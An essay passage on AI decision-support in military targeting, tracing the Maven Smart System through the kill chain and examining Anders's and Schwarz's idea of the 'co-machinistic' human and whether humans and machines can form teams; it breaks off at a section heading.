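# Human-machine co-operation and the "co-machinistic" human in AI-enabled military systems

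## How people and machines share military decisions

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people decide what to attack. Software searches drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals for possible targets, ranks them and proposes weapons to use against them. An officer then approves, changes or rejects the proposal. Militaries use the term "human-machine teaming" when people and partly autonomous systems share a task and depend on each other to complete it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more sceptical. She uses the word "co-machinistic" (*mitmaschinell*), borrowed from the philosopher Günther Anders, to describe a human who has come to work according to the logic of the machines around them. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether such a person still controls the use of force.

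Public debate about military AI at first centred on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, come close to this. Militaries usually operate them with human approval, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that apply force without approval in the last stage of an attack.

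A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode distinguishes three uses. Descriptive software collects and presents data, predictive software estimates what will happen next, and prescriptive software advises on what to do. One product can come to do all three without changing the formal position of the person who decides.

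Writers on the subject usually describe the human's position in relation to a decision loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, though this covers both an officer who studies one target before an attack and an officer who picks from a list. A person on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have little time to stop it. Bode reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for systems with nobody in or on the loop. But by the usual definition, a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it is also autonomous, because it needs no further human act to fire. Decision-support systems keep a person in the loop, which is a large part of why governments have found them easier to defend.

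### The Maven Smart System

Enough is now public about the Maven Smart System, the main American decision-support system, to follow step by step how it works. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the software. Much of the account therefore comes from people with a stake in the system's success.

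Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* recounts. The United States had more cameras in the air over Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts to watch the footage, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing what they recorded. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which integrates and analyses large datasets, replaced it. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those models' output, along with much other information.

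The platform combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, signals intelligence and location data on one map. According to Manson's reporting, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems for the same information and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, estimated that they spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and the other 97 per cent assembling it. His estimate is rough and he had a stake in the project, but the complaint was common.

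Maven has since come into widespread use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command used it. That month Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed that it become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) connected this growth with the war in Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, and Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available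 service-wide* (2026). Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the platform also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Many of the 100,000 users may therefore never use it for targeting.

### One target through the kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US Air Force doctrine lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A plainer version is find, identify, prioritise, approve, strike and assess. Suppose the target is a lorry-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse.

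Finding the launcher is the step that software has taken over most completely. Computer-vision models scan the incoming imagery and draw a box around anything that resembles a category they have learned, such as a vehicle, a building or a weapons store. People decide where to point the drones and satellites, and can use Maven to task them, but they cannot look at everything that comes back. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. If the model misses the launcher, it may well go unseen. Analysts also missed things before the software, because they had no time to watch all the footage, but now the things missed are those the model fails to recognise.

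Next, someone has to establish what the box on the screen contains. The software labels it and shows other evidence from the same spot, such as a radar return or an intercepted radio call. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward and says the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this. The analyst also has to check for things that the box and label don't show. Even if "launcher" is the correct label, the vehicle may be a wreck or a decoy, or families may be sheltering in the warehouse beside it.

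The launcher has to be ranked against many other detections because they compete for the same aircraft and missiles. Commanders set the aims of the operation, which determine which targets matter, and software can then rank the targets. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Moving a detection into the targeting workflow takes very little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrating the step with the words "left click, right click, left click".

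From there the system generates courses of action. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to the target, and the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer with the necessary authority, often advised by a military lawyer, then approves one of the options or rejects them all. In the report that Newsmax carried, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That seems a fair description of the approval step.

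A strike used to require additional people to pass the coordinates to whoever held the weapon. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that the platform could automate this step. According to Rozouvan in *Special Report*, once an operator approves a target, the system can connect the firing circuit from the sensor to the effector (the missile, gun or drone that does the damage). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. This is still decision support, since nothing happens until somebody approves, but it removes the people between approval and firing who might have questioned the decision.

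After the strike, the user sees the result through the same sensors and on the same screen. Someone must judge whether the launcher is destroyed, whether it needs a second strike and who else was there. That last judgement is the hardest to make from above, and it ought to inform the next identification.

Large language models, which generate and summarise text, were added to the chain later. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. According to a BBC report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts organised imagery in Maven and then fed the data to Anthropic's model Claude and other language models for tasks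 such as identifying possible targets. Officials also frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. An officer at the top may therefore approve the launcher based on a summary that a model helped to write.

The Pentagon said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had already taken over without disrupting operations. Sankar has an interest in saying this because Palantir supplies the product. If he is right, the models behind the summaries changed during a war while the approving officer's job formally stayed the same.

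### Levels of automation

Engineers studied how to divide such tasks between people and machines long before modern AI. In a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts while ignoring the human. The middle of the scale matters most for weapons. In the later and better-known wording, a level 3 computer narrows the choice to a few options and a level 4 computer suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts. Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore changes the human's position from in the loop to on the loop.

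Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the launcher case, Maven does nearly all of the acquiring and much of the analysis. It shortlists weapons, which puts selection at about level 3, and execution reaches level 5 with the automated link that Janes describes. A single number for the whole system would hide these differences, and so does the phrase "human in the loop", which describes only the later functions.

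### A decision as the output of a process

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military organisation's decision to strike is the output of a process, rather than a single moment with one person in charge. It compares the process to a recipe, in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the dinner, whoever eats it. By the time the officer sees the launcher, engineers have chosen the images that taught the model what a launcher looks like, somebody has set how confident the model must be before a box appears, and others have decided which data feeds count and how to score one weapon against another. The officer made none of these choices, but each affects what the officer can approve.

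US Army doctrine already works somewhat like this without AI. Planners mark "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to have to make a key decision, and list the available courses of action beforehand in a table called a decision support matrix. During the operation, the staff compare incoming reports with the criteria in the table. If software does this comparison instead, it influences when the commander believes a decision is due, as well as what that decision is about.

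Commanders have always chosen from options that a staff prepared, on evidence they did not gather, and nobody concluded that they had lost control of their armies. The objection that none of this is new therefore has force, but the number of people in the process also matters. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS cites. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used roughly 20. The assessment measured output and did not measure how many mistakes the larger staff caught or made. Still, a process with 20 people has fewer points at which someone can notice that the warehouse is occupied.

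The people who build these systems also call targeting a process, and they find that reassuring. Sankar describes it that way to rebut the idea that the choice is left to a machine. Cukor's figures might also suggest that analysts who no longer spend their days collecting data have more time to think, provided they aren't given more targets to fill that time. The early steps, at least, are coming to involve fewer people. According to a passage of a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin to send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human hands involved.

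Bode concludes that a person placed only at the end of such a process may provide no more than the appearance of control. Military leaders answer by pointing to that person's role. The head of US Central Command, for example, has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Gupta quotes this promise and replies that signing off on a strike is different from controlling it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before Congress in September 2026 similarly argued that human approval may not be enough.

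## What it means to become "co-machinistic"

A person who approves strikes on a machine's recommendation all day may come to think differently about them. The word "co-machinistic" refers to that change. Günther Anders (1902–1992) used it in *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We, Sons of Eichmann"), his 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders wanted to know how so many people could have taken part in murder as though it were one more production process, and whether it could happen again. According to Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, he thought that Nazi ideology explained only part of it, and that the rest lay in a world that was "transforming into a machine", where people could do their jobs well and know very little about the result.

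Two claims about machines support this. Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* describes the first, the principle of maximum performance (*Maximalleistung*): a machine exists to produce as much as it can. The second is that machines expand. A loom that can run all night is of little use unless yarn arrives all night, a mechanic is on call and customers buy cloth as fast as the loom makes it. Lukoschik's *Maschinerie und die abgetötete menschliche Tätigkeit* (2003) quotes Anders's list of such outside processes, which includes maintenance, energy supply, demand and even the pace of consumption. All of them have to become as reliable as the machine. Once they are, they and the machine form a larger machine, which depends on outside processes of its own, so the expansion would stop only when nothing was left outside.

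People who depend on an expensive machine have their own reasons to remove whatever slows it down, which explains the process Anders described without his metaphor of machines as conquerors. If software can propose a target in seconds and a lawyer takes an hour to review it, the review becomes the bottleneck, and somebody will ask how to shorten it.

Schwarz and Political Theology both apply "co-machinistic" to people, but the idea behind it is wider. Anders's list consists mostly of processes and supplies, and the letter refers to the whole world. In targeting, too, the operator is one of several things that have to fit the machine. Somebody has to turn the battlefield into labelled data before the software can handle it, and whatever can't be converted is left out.

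### Promethean shame and the Promethean gap

Anders had already described why people might want to fit. *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human"; Anders, 1956) includes diary entries about a tour of a technical exhibition in California in March 1942. Anders spent the tour watching his companion, T., who behaved oddly. Whenever one of the complicated machines began to work, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his hands because they were clumsy compared with the machines. He named the feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth, and defined it as shame at the humiliatingly high quality of things that people have made themselves. On this reading, T. was most ashamed of having been born, rather than calculated in every part by engineers as the machines were.

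When Anders read these entries aloud, someone objected that people should be proud of machines they had built. Anders asked who had built them. Ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries had not, and to them a computer was a strange object that could do astonishing things. The same is true of an officer who uses Maven. Arguments for military AI also include comparisons like T.'s. Maxar's estimate of how long one analyst would need to go through a day of its imagery makes the analyst look deficient, though no analyst faced a job of that size before satellites produced so many images.

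The "Promethean gap" (*das prometheische Gefälle*) is the distance between people and the world of their products, which grows every day. Anders found it between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience. He wrote that people can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and can bomb hundreds of thousands of people without being able to mourn them. His example is an American bomber pilot who had helped to destroy cities without reflecting on it, tried after the war to take in what he had done, and finally retreated to a monastery. A year later, newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it."

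Shame motivates people to keep up with their machines, but the gap limits how far they can. Anders accepted that people try frantically to match the pace of their products, but he doubted that they succeed, because human imagination and feeling stretch only so far. An officer could therefore be only partly co-machinistic. He might approve forty targets in an afternoon, at the speed the system allows, and still be no better than anyone else at grasping what forty strikes amount to.

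In the same book, Anders argued that modern devices are "prior decisions" (*Vorentscheidungen*), which settle a good deal before their users choose anything. He no longer considered them means, because people look for a means only after settling on an end. The book opens with a newspaper item about condemned prisoners who could freely choose whether to have the beans in their last meal sweet or sour. An officer using a decision-support system to compare three ways to strike a missile launcher is better off than the prisoners, because the officer may reject all three. But the options on the screen concern how to strike, and the launcher is already a candidate target by the time the officer sees them.

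### Schwarz's argument

Schwarz applied these ideas to targeting in two 2021 articles. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* is about moral agency. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* is about whether anyone can stay in charge of such weapons. It also covers systems such as Maven that select targets and wait for a person to approve them.

Both articles start from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Some of his work had grown out of automatic gun control in the Second World War. In 1960 he warned that people and computing machines were "two agencies essentially foreign to each other", working on very different timescales. A machine could act so fast that people with the power to change its course might not have the information to know they should intervene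 until it had finished.

Schwarz doesn't lay out her own case in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Operators are parts of a system that shapes how they see and act.
2. They cannot adequately understand how the system reaches its results.
3. They defer to it.
4. It leaves them too little time to deliberate.
5. Their moral judgement weakens as a result.

Nobody can guarantee that co-machinistic humans keep meaningful control. To have it, they need the information, time, understanding and power to decide on a use of force, not just formally approve it.

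Much of the support for the first premise comes from everyday technology. Schwarz observes that a red badge on a phone app makes users more likely to open the app, and that they eventually start waiting for the badge. Such interfaces encourage people to act rather than do nothing. She thinks military screens could well have the same effect, but admits that there is too little research on them. Later research on automation and habits is more directly relevant.

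The argument for the second premise is based on how neural networks learn. Engineers choose the training data and the goal, but the network develops its own rules, which may be nothing like a person's. Schwarz cites a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She also compares an AI recommendation with an order from a human commander. An operator usually knows something about the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and so has some basis for questioning the order. The operator has much less basis for questioning the software's recommendation.

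In her account, people defer to computers partly because they reason quickly and automatically by default, and this kind of reasoning tends to ignore missing evidence. They also treat a system that produces sensible-looking answers as if it had intentions and expertise. Experiments on automation bias (a tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence) support this premise more firmly than her philosophical sources can.

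Schwarz's example of time pressure is Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles and can finish an engagement within a few seconds. Slower systems, such as software that predicts what a target will do next, can also hurry people by encouraging them to act before it happens, though evidence on approval is needed to judge how much this shortens real reviews.

The fifth premise is that people have to practise moral judgement. Schwarz borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from the military ethicist David Whetham to describe how doing the right thing is easier if you have worked through a similar situation before. Operators get less of this practice when software settles part of the moral question for them. A decline in their judgement would be harder to measure than a decline in reaction time.

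A theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza connects all this to control. As Schwarz uses the theory, responsible people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may happen, and decide by a process that is their own. Opacity and haste deprive operators of that knowledge. If operators go along with how the screen frames a choice, the process is hardly their own.

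Schwarz's conclusion is weaker than some summaries of it suggest. She is "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a moral decision requires, but she claims only that the conditions for it cannot be ensured, so a particular officer could still be fully in control on a particular day. She also keeps meaningful human control as a legal standard, since it slows the drive towards autonomy. She grants that training and long experience with one system might overcome both operators' deference to the machine and their tendency to see a mind in it, but argues that the software changes too often for them to build a reliable mental model of what the system does and when it fails. The reported mid-war replacement of Maven's language models fits that worry. Still, a command could freeze a version until its operators had learned it, so the obstacle is partly a matter of how armies buy and update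 software.

### Would the argument hold for an accurate machine?

Many of the examples in the two articles are software errors. One algorithm classified a turtle as a rifle, and pedestrian detectors were worse at detecting people with darker skin. Image recognition has improved since 2021, so it matters how much of the argument depends on such errors.

The first premise holds even if the machine makes no errors, because an accurate system still determines what appears on the screen and so shapes what the operator attends to. Lack of time doesn't depend on error either, and a good record may worsen it, since commanders will see less reason to slow down. The fifth premise also holds without errors, because officers who rarely have cause to disagree with the software get little practice at disagreeing.

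The second premise is also true of accurate networks, because a network that is nearly always right may be no easier to understand than a bad one. But misunderstanding an accurate network will lead to fewer wrong strikes. The harm from deference depends most on error, since following a reliable adviser is sensible and leads to a wrong strike only when the adviser is wrong. A separate objection to deference remains, which is that someone who always agrees isn't really deciding.

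Even if software recognised a launcher correctly every time, that accuracy would not establish whether destroying it is worth the lives of the families in the warehouse next door. Measuring an error rate for that kind of judgement would require an agreed list of right answers, which does not exist. Schwarz, following Anders, also objects that computation admits only what can become data, so that deaths and ruined countries are entered as figures of profit and loss.

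A defender of the technology might accept all of this and ask why it matters, if the accurate system kills fewer civilians. Schwarz would answer that killing should remain troubling to the people who do it, and that somebody has to feel the weight of the decision. This is a moral claim, so improving the software cannot prove or refute it. It will not persuade people who care only about the number of dead, but those who think a person is owed a human decision about their death (a view that goes beyond anything in Wiener) will object to the accurate machine almost as much as to the inaccurate one.

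### What the word adds to its neighbours

People usually think of weapons as neutral tools. The user picks the goal and answers for what happens. Schwarz concedes that this view is practical, because it makes clear whom to hold responsible, and that it works tolerably for a rifle or a tank. But she thinks it fails for systems designed to act with some independence, and that it hides how an army's weapons can influence its goals.

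Her alternative borrows from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who calls a network of people and technical systems a "cognitive assemblage" when the decisions of each affect the others. Much of this influence is unconscious. For instance, a digital assistant takes over some of its users' memory and sense of direction, and makes them behave a little more alike. Bode uses the related idea of distributed agency, in which people and machines produce choices and actions together. Both ideas cover who takes part in a decision, but not who has adapted to whom. An assemblage could in principle make its human members more thoughtful, whereas "co-machinistic" refers specifically to a person taking on the machine's pace and standards.

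The "centaur" is a more hopeful picture of the same pair. The term comes from chess, where a human and a program sometimes play as one side, and the human is meant to supply judgement while the program calculates. If the human begins to choose only the moves the program would choose, the pair may win more games, and it will still look like a centaur to anyone who doesn't examine how the human decides.

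Hannah Arendt, who attended Adolf Eichmann's trial, portrayed him as a functionary who could have thought about what he was doing but didn't. The co-machinistic officer's problem is closer to that of the bomber pilot in the monastery, who thought about little besides what he had done and still couldn't grasp it. Anders attributes this problem to the mismatch between what people can now do and what anyone can imagine, which can affect a conscientious person as much as a careless one. The co-machinistic officer is therefore easier to sympathise with than Arendt's Eichmann, and exhortation is less likely to help.

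### The gun crew and the pilot

Fitting oneself to a machine is often just a skill, and even deferring to one is not always a moral loss. The members of a gun crew drill to load, aim and fire in a fixed order, timed to the cycle of the gun, and the drill makes them good at their work. A pilot flying in cloud has to defer to the instruments. Without a visible horizon, a long turn can feel like level flight, so the pilot must learn to believe the instruments over their own bodily sensations.

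According to Lukoschik, Anders held that a tool becomes part of the user's body, like an extra organ, whereas a machine absorbs the worker into its own operation. An experienced pilot arguably uses the instrument panel as a tool in this sense. The gun crew looks more absorbed, because it works at the gun's pace. But the crew doesn't seem to have lost anything important by learning to load quickly, so absorption by itself can't be what is wrong.

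What the person has handed over, and whether they can still check it, seems to matter more. The pilot's instruments measure a few physical quantities that the pilot understands. If the artificial horizon fails, its reading will soon conflict with those of the altimeter and the airspeed indicator. The pilot also still decides where to go. The crew's drill governs how to fire, and a crew that knows its gun can usually tell when something is wrong with it. Both the pilot and the crew adjust how they carry out a task.

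An analyst who can read Maven's yellow boxes at a glance, and who checks the doubtful ones against the raw video, has acquired something like the pilot's skill. Adapting to the software becomes a loss when it changes the reasons for a strike. For example, an analyst might confirm a label because labels are usually right, and an officer might approve the strike because the analyst confirmed the label. Both would then be relying on the software without having looked at the lorry themselves.

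Anders would have judged the gun crew more harshly. A crew that fires at map coordinates several miles away never sees the people it kills, and the gap between what it does and what it feels is as wide as anywhere. This counts somewhat against Schwarz, because long-range weapons separated soldiers from the results of their actions well before AI did. Decision-support systems go further because they have started to move the choice of target into the machinery.

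### Objections and replies

Critics often call this view technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history and people merely follow. Political Theology replies that Anders criticised people for complying with technology as much as he criticised technology, and that he held everyone responsible, including himself. A determinist would be unlikely to write an open letter appealing to a man to face his father's crimes, as Anders did. The reply is more convincing about responsibility than about freedom. In 1956 Anders called technology our fate and doubted that we could direct it. When someone at a conference pointed out that people could switch off their television sets, he answered that it would change nothing, because those who abstained would still live among people whom television had shaped. Similarly, an officer who ignored Maven would still work on a staff that relied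 on it for planning.

But in the same introduction, Anders describes the campaign to abolish the atomic bomb as a debate about whether to destroy a device. If that debate was worth having, people acting together can do what a lone abstainer can't. For military AI, this places more responsibility on commands and governments, which can set the pace of a targeting process, than on the individual who has to keep up with it.

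A second objection is that soldiers have always been parts of a larger machine. Schwarz grants this, and Anders would have agreed, since Lukoschik explains that he counted institutions such as firms and administrations as machines. Schwarz replies that the soldier's part is changing. Armies used to standardise how soldiers moved and fired, and now AI is entering the judgement of whether to kill. Her comparison between a commander and an algorithm partly supports this. A soldier can question a commander down the corridor, but one who received coordinates from a distant headquarters in 1944 knew about as little of the reasoning behind them as a Maven user does now. The difference is therefore one of degree, and its size depends heavily on which soldier we compare.

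The most serious objection is that the claim is hard to falsify. Anders met an early version of it from someone who had never observed any Promethean shame. He replied that shame hides itself, so one usually has to infer it from behaviour. In the diary he even took T.'s silence during the tour as support for his theory. If visible shame confirms the theory and the absence of visible shame is taken as concealment, no behaviour could count against it. Anders also defended exaggeration as a method, arguing that some changes in people are so unfinished that they remain invisible unless a writer depicts them as complete, much as a microscope has to enlarge its object. The comparison is somewhat generous to his method, because anyone can check one microscope against another.

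His defence does suggest reading "co-machinistic" as a description of the end point of a process, written as though people had already reached it. Actual operators may be at any stage. Schwarz's premises are easier to test than the shame, since most of them concern what people do. If officers who had used a targeting system for a year still caught planted errors as often as newcomers did, took longer over doubtful cases, and could justify a strike with reasons that hadn't come from the screen, it would be hard to call them co-machinistic, however well they had learned to work with the machine.

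## Whether a human and a machine can be a team

When an operator adopts the software's pace and standards, only the operator has adjusted. "Human-machine teaming" implies a more equal arrangement, in which each covers the other's weaknesses and both learn. But armed forces use the term so freely that it is often unclear what they are claiming.

### What counts as a team

In a 2018 concept note, the UK Ministry of Defence defined human-machine teaming as "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence … and robotics into warfighting systems". *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a review for the Swiss defence department, objects that this definition covers almost anything. In its example, an operator flies a drone whose software recognises a target, and the operator or an artillery unit then destroys the target. This fits the ministry's definition because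 a human, a robot and an AI have worked together effectively, but the operator has only used a sophisticated tool.

American usage of "team" can be just as loose. The US Army presents the robots in Project Convergence, its series of battlefield experiments, as a way of "offloading risk" and giving soldiers more information. These benefits don't establish that soldiers and robots are a team, since a good radio could also give soldiers more information.

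*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming more precisely, as a military process with a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. The study was a joint project of two defence think tanks, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in Britain and the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States. In such a loop, an operator limits what an uncrewed aircraft does by giving it rules of engagement. The aircraft then classifies targets by itself, and its reports change what the operator decides next. Artillery has no such loop, because the crew can predict what the gun will do and the gun never produces information that the crew has to take into account.

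The loop also distinguishes teaming from supervision. Someone watching a defensive gun that fires by itself can stop it, but contributes nothing while it runs well. A fully autonomous system needs people only to design and start it.

The two studies use "collaboration" differently. Kaushal and colleagues apply it to thinking tasks such as planning, and reserve "teaming" for tasks in physical space. Rickli and colleagues place it in the middle of a scale from tool to teammate. An analyst at a Maven screen is therefore collaborating under the first definition, but closer to using a tool under the second.

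Rickli and colleagues take their standard for a team from research on human teams. Eduardo Salas and colleagues defined a team in 1992 as two or more people, each with a role, who interact "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively" towards a goal they all value. A 2023 review by Berretta and colleagues extended this definition to teams that include AI, which require complementary abilities, roles that change as the work goes on, two-way communication, shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models and trust.

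In practice, this means the members share a goal, need each other's contributions, can roughly predict each other and can communicate what they know and intend. Military teams also need accountability, which neither definition mentions, perhaps because members of a human team can normally answer for what they did.

### Why armed forces want teams

The main argument is that people and machines are good at different things. According to Kaushal and colleagues, people are generally better at creative exploration and tasks that depend on context, while machines are better at processing huge volumes of data and at fast, precise repetition. If software does the sorting, officers can give more attention to working out what the enemy intends. Automating staff work could also let a smaller headquarters control more forces.

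Rickli and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Ukraine was losing over 10,000 drones a month. No army could replace tanks or fighter jets at anything like that rate, so armies want cheap machines in large quantities. One person can't steer many of them at once, which is a reason to give them some autonomy. Robots can also dispose of bombs or scout heavily defended airspace without putting a crew at risk.

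Kaushal and colleagues are cautious about how many lives this would save. A side that gets past its enemy's machines will probably go on to attack the people behind them, so one army might lose very few people and the other many. A small group of operators is also a tempting target, and an enemy who can't reach them on the battlefield may attack them where they sleep. Iraq did this in 1991, when it hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia with a ballistic missile. Armies won't necessarily shrink either, since somebody has to repair and supply the machines.

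The study advises militaries to find the bottlenecks in their operations, delegate as much as possible to machines and move people to "the boundaries of machine capabilities". This is a sensible way to divide labour, but it is also close to what Anders feared, because the machine's capabilities determine where people work, and the boundary moves whenever the machine improves. The study stresses that teaming differs from full autonomy, but it also describes teams as possible stepping stones towards greater autonomy.

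### A pilot with an uncrewed wingman

A "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and autonomously carries out the pilot's instructions. Rickli and colleagues report that an onboard AI system flew one, the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, alongside crewed aircraft in October 2023.

The pilot and the drone are clearly interdependent. The drone gives the pilot sensors and weapons in places too dangerous for the pilot to fly, and it needs somebody to give it a task and rules. They can communicate in both directions, although an enemy will try to jam the link.

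Prediction is more one-sided. A pilot may learn with practice how the drone behaves, but the drone has no comparable model of the pilot. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called AI's inability to represent and model its human partners the biggest single obstacle to effective teaming. Some pilots may not use a machine long enough to learn how it behaves. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes DARPA tests in which a pilot switched off the AI assistant in his cockpit before it could help, because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

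The pilot and the drone share a goal only in a limited sense. Both serve the mission, but the pilot also wants to survive, while much of the drone's value comes from being expendable. Rickli and colleagues quote one set of criteria under which teammates act with benevolence towards each other, but a pilot who risked a crewed fighter to rescue the drone would defeat the drone's purpose. If the drone hits the wrong target, punishing it would be pointless, so people have to answer for the mistake. The pair works like a team in most practical respects but lacks the loyalty and shared responsibility that people expect from one.

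### An analyst with a ranked target list

An analyst might work down a list of possible targets ranked by software. The analyst couldn't search all the imagery alone, and no target goes forward without the analyst's approval, so the work depends on both. But the ranking is finished before the analyst sees the list. Rejecting an entry may help engineers train a later version, but it need not change how the software ranks the next one. The software gives each entry a label and a rank, and the analyst responds with a click. A language model might let the analyst ask for reasons, but its explanation, however fluent, may not describe how the software produced the ranking.

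A target list can also stop serving the commander's goal without anyone deciding that it should. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, gives the example of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. He argues that foot soldiers came to dominate the lists because they were quicker to find than senior commanders, even though they mattered less to the campaign. His account relies on reports about a secret system and may be wrong.

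Rickli and colleagues place Maven between a tool and a collaborator, and the wingman between a collaborator and a teammate. In February 2024 they concluded that real human-machine teams did not yet exist. Part of that judgement is now out of date. They described Maven as software for detecting objects in surveillance footage, and they quoted a list of abilities that machine teammates would still need, including proposing and evaluating solutions. Planning software now does some of this, but a better model doesn't by itself change how the analyst works with its output.

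### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

*Do We Collaborate with What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023) argues that even "collaboration" is misleading, because the word suggests that the parties have a similar status and are capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. Current AI systems don't have that status, and they are products that companies design and control. An analyst who thinks of Maven as a colleague may forget that Palantir decides much of what it does and can replace the models it runs on.

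The word "teammate" may also affect how operators judge the machine. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, draws on a psychological theory of why people attribute human traits to things. People know far more about other people than about machines, so they explain a machine's behaviour as they would a person's. They do this more when they badly need to understand the machine and when they are lonely. Soldiers in combat may meet all three conditions. Developers sometimes encourage the tendency because it makes people more willing to accept a system.

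Johnson expects several harms to follow. Operators may mistake the machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence, and try less hard because they think a capable partner is doing the work. They may feel less responsible for the outcome and blame the machine when something goes wrong. Some might even come to care more about a machine on their own side than about the people on the other side.

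These are mostly predictions. Johnson takes his evidence from civilian studies, calls much of his discussion conceptual and speculative, and says that the evidence linking human-like treatment of machines to accidents is anecdotal. The pilot who switched off his assistant did not overestimate how much it understood. Automation bias has much better experimental support, but people can show it without seeing the machine as a person, for example when they defer to a spreadsheet.

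A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed doubted that human teams were a useful standard, since machines are so different from people. Some writers prefer to compare the operator with the handler of a working animal, who relies on the animal without treating it as an equal. This seems right as far as the engineering goes, because a wingman can be useful whatever we call it. But the name matters when it leads people to expect things only a person can give. An officer who hears that a "teammate" has checked a target may reasonably assume that somebody has thought about whether to strike it.

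### Whether both sides adapt

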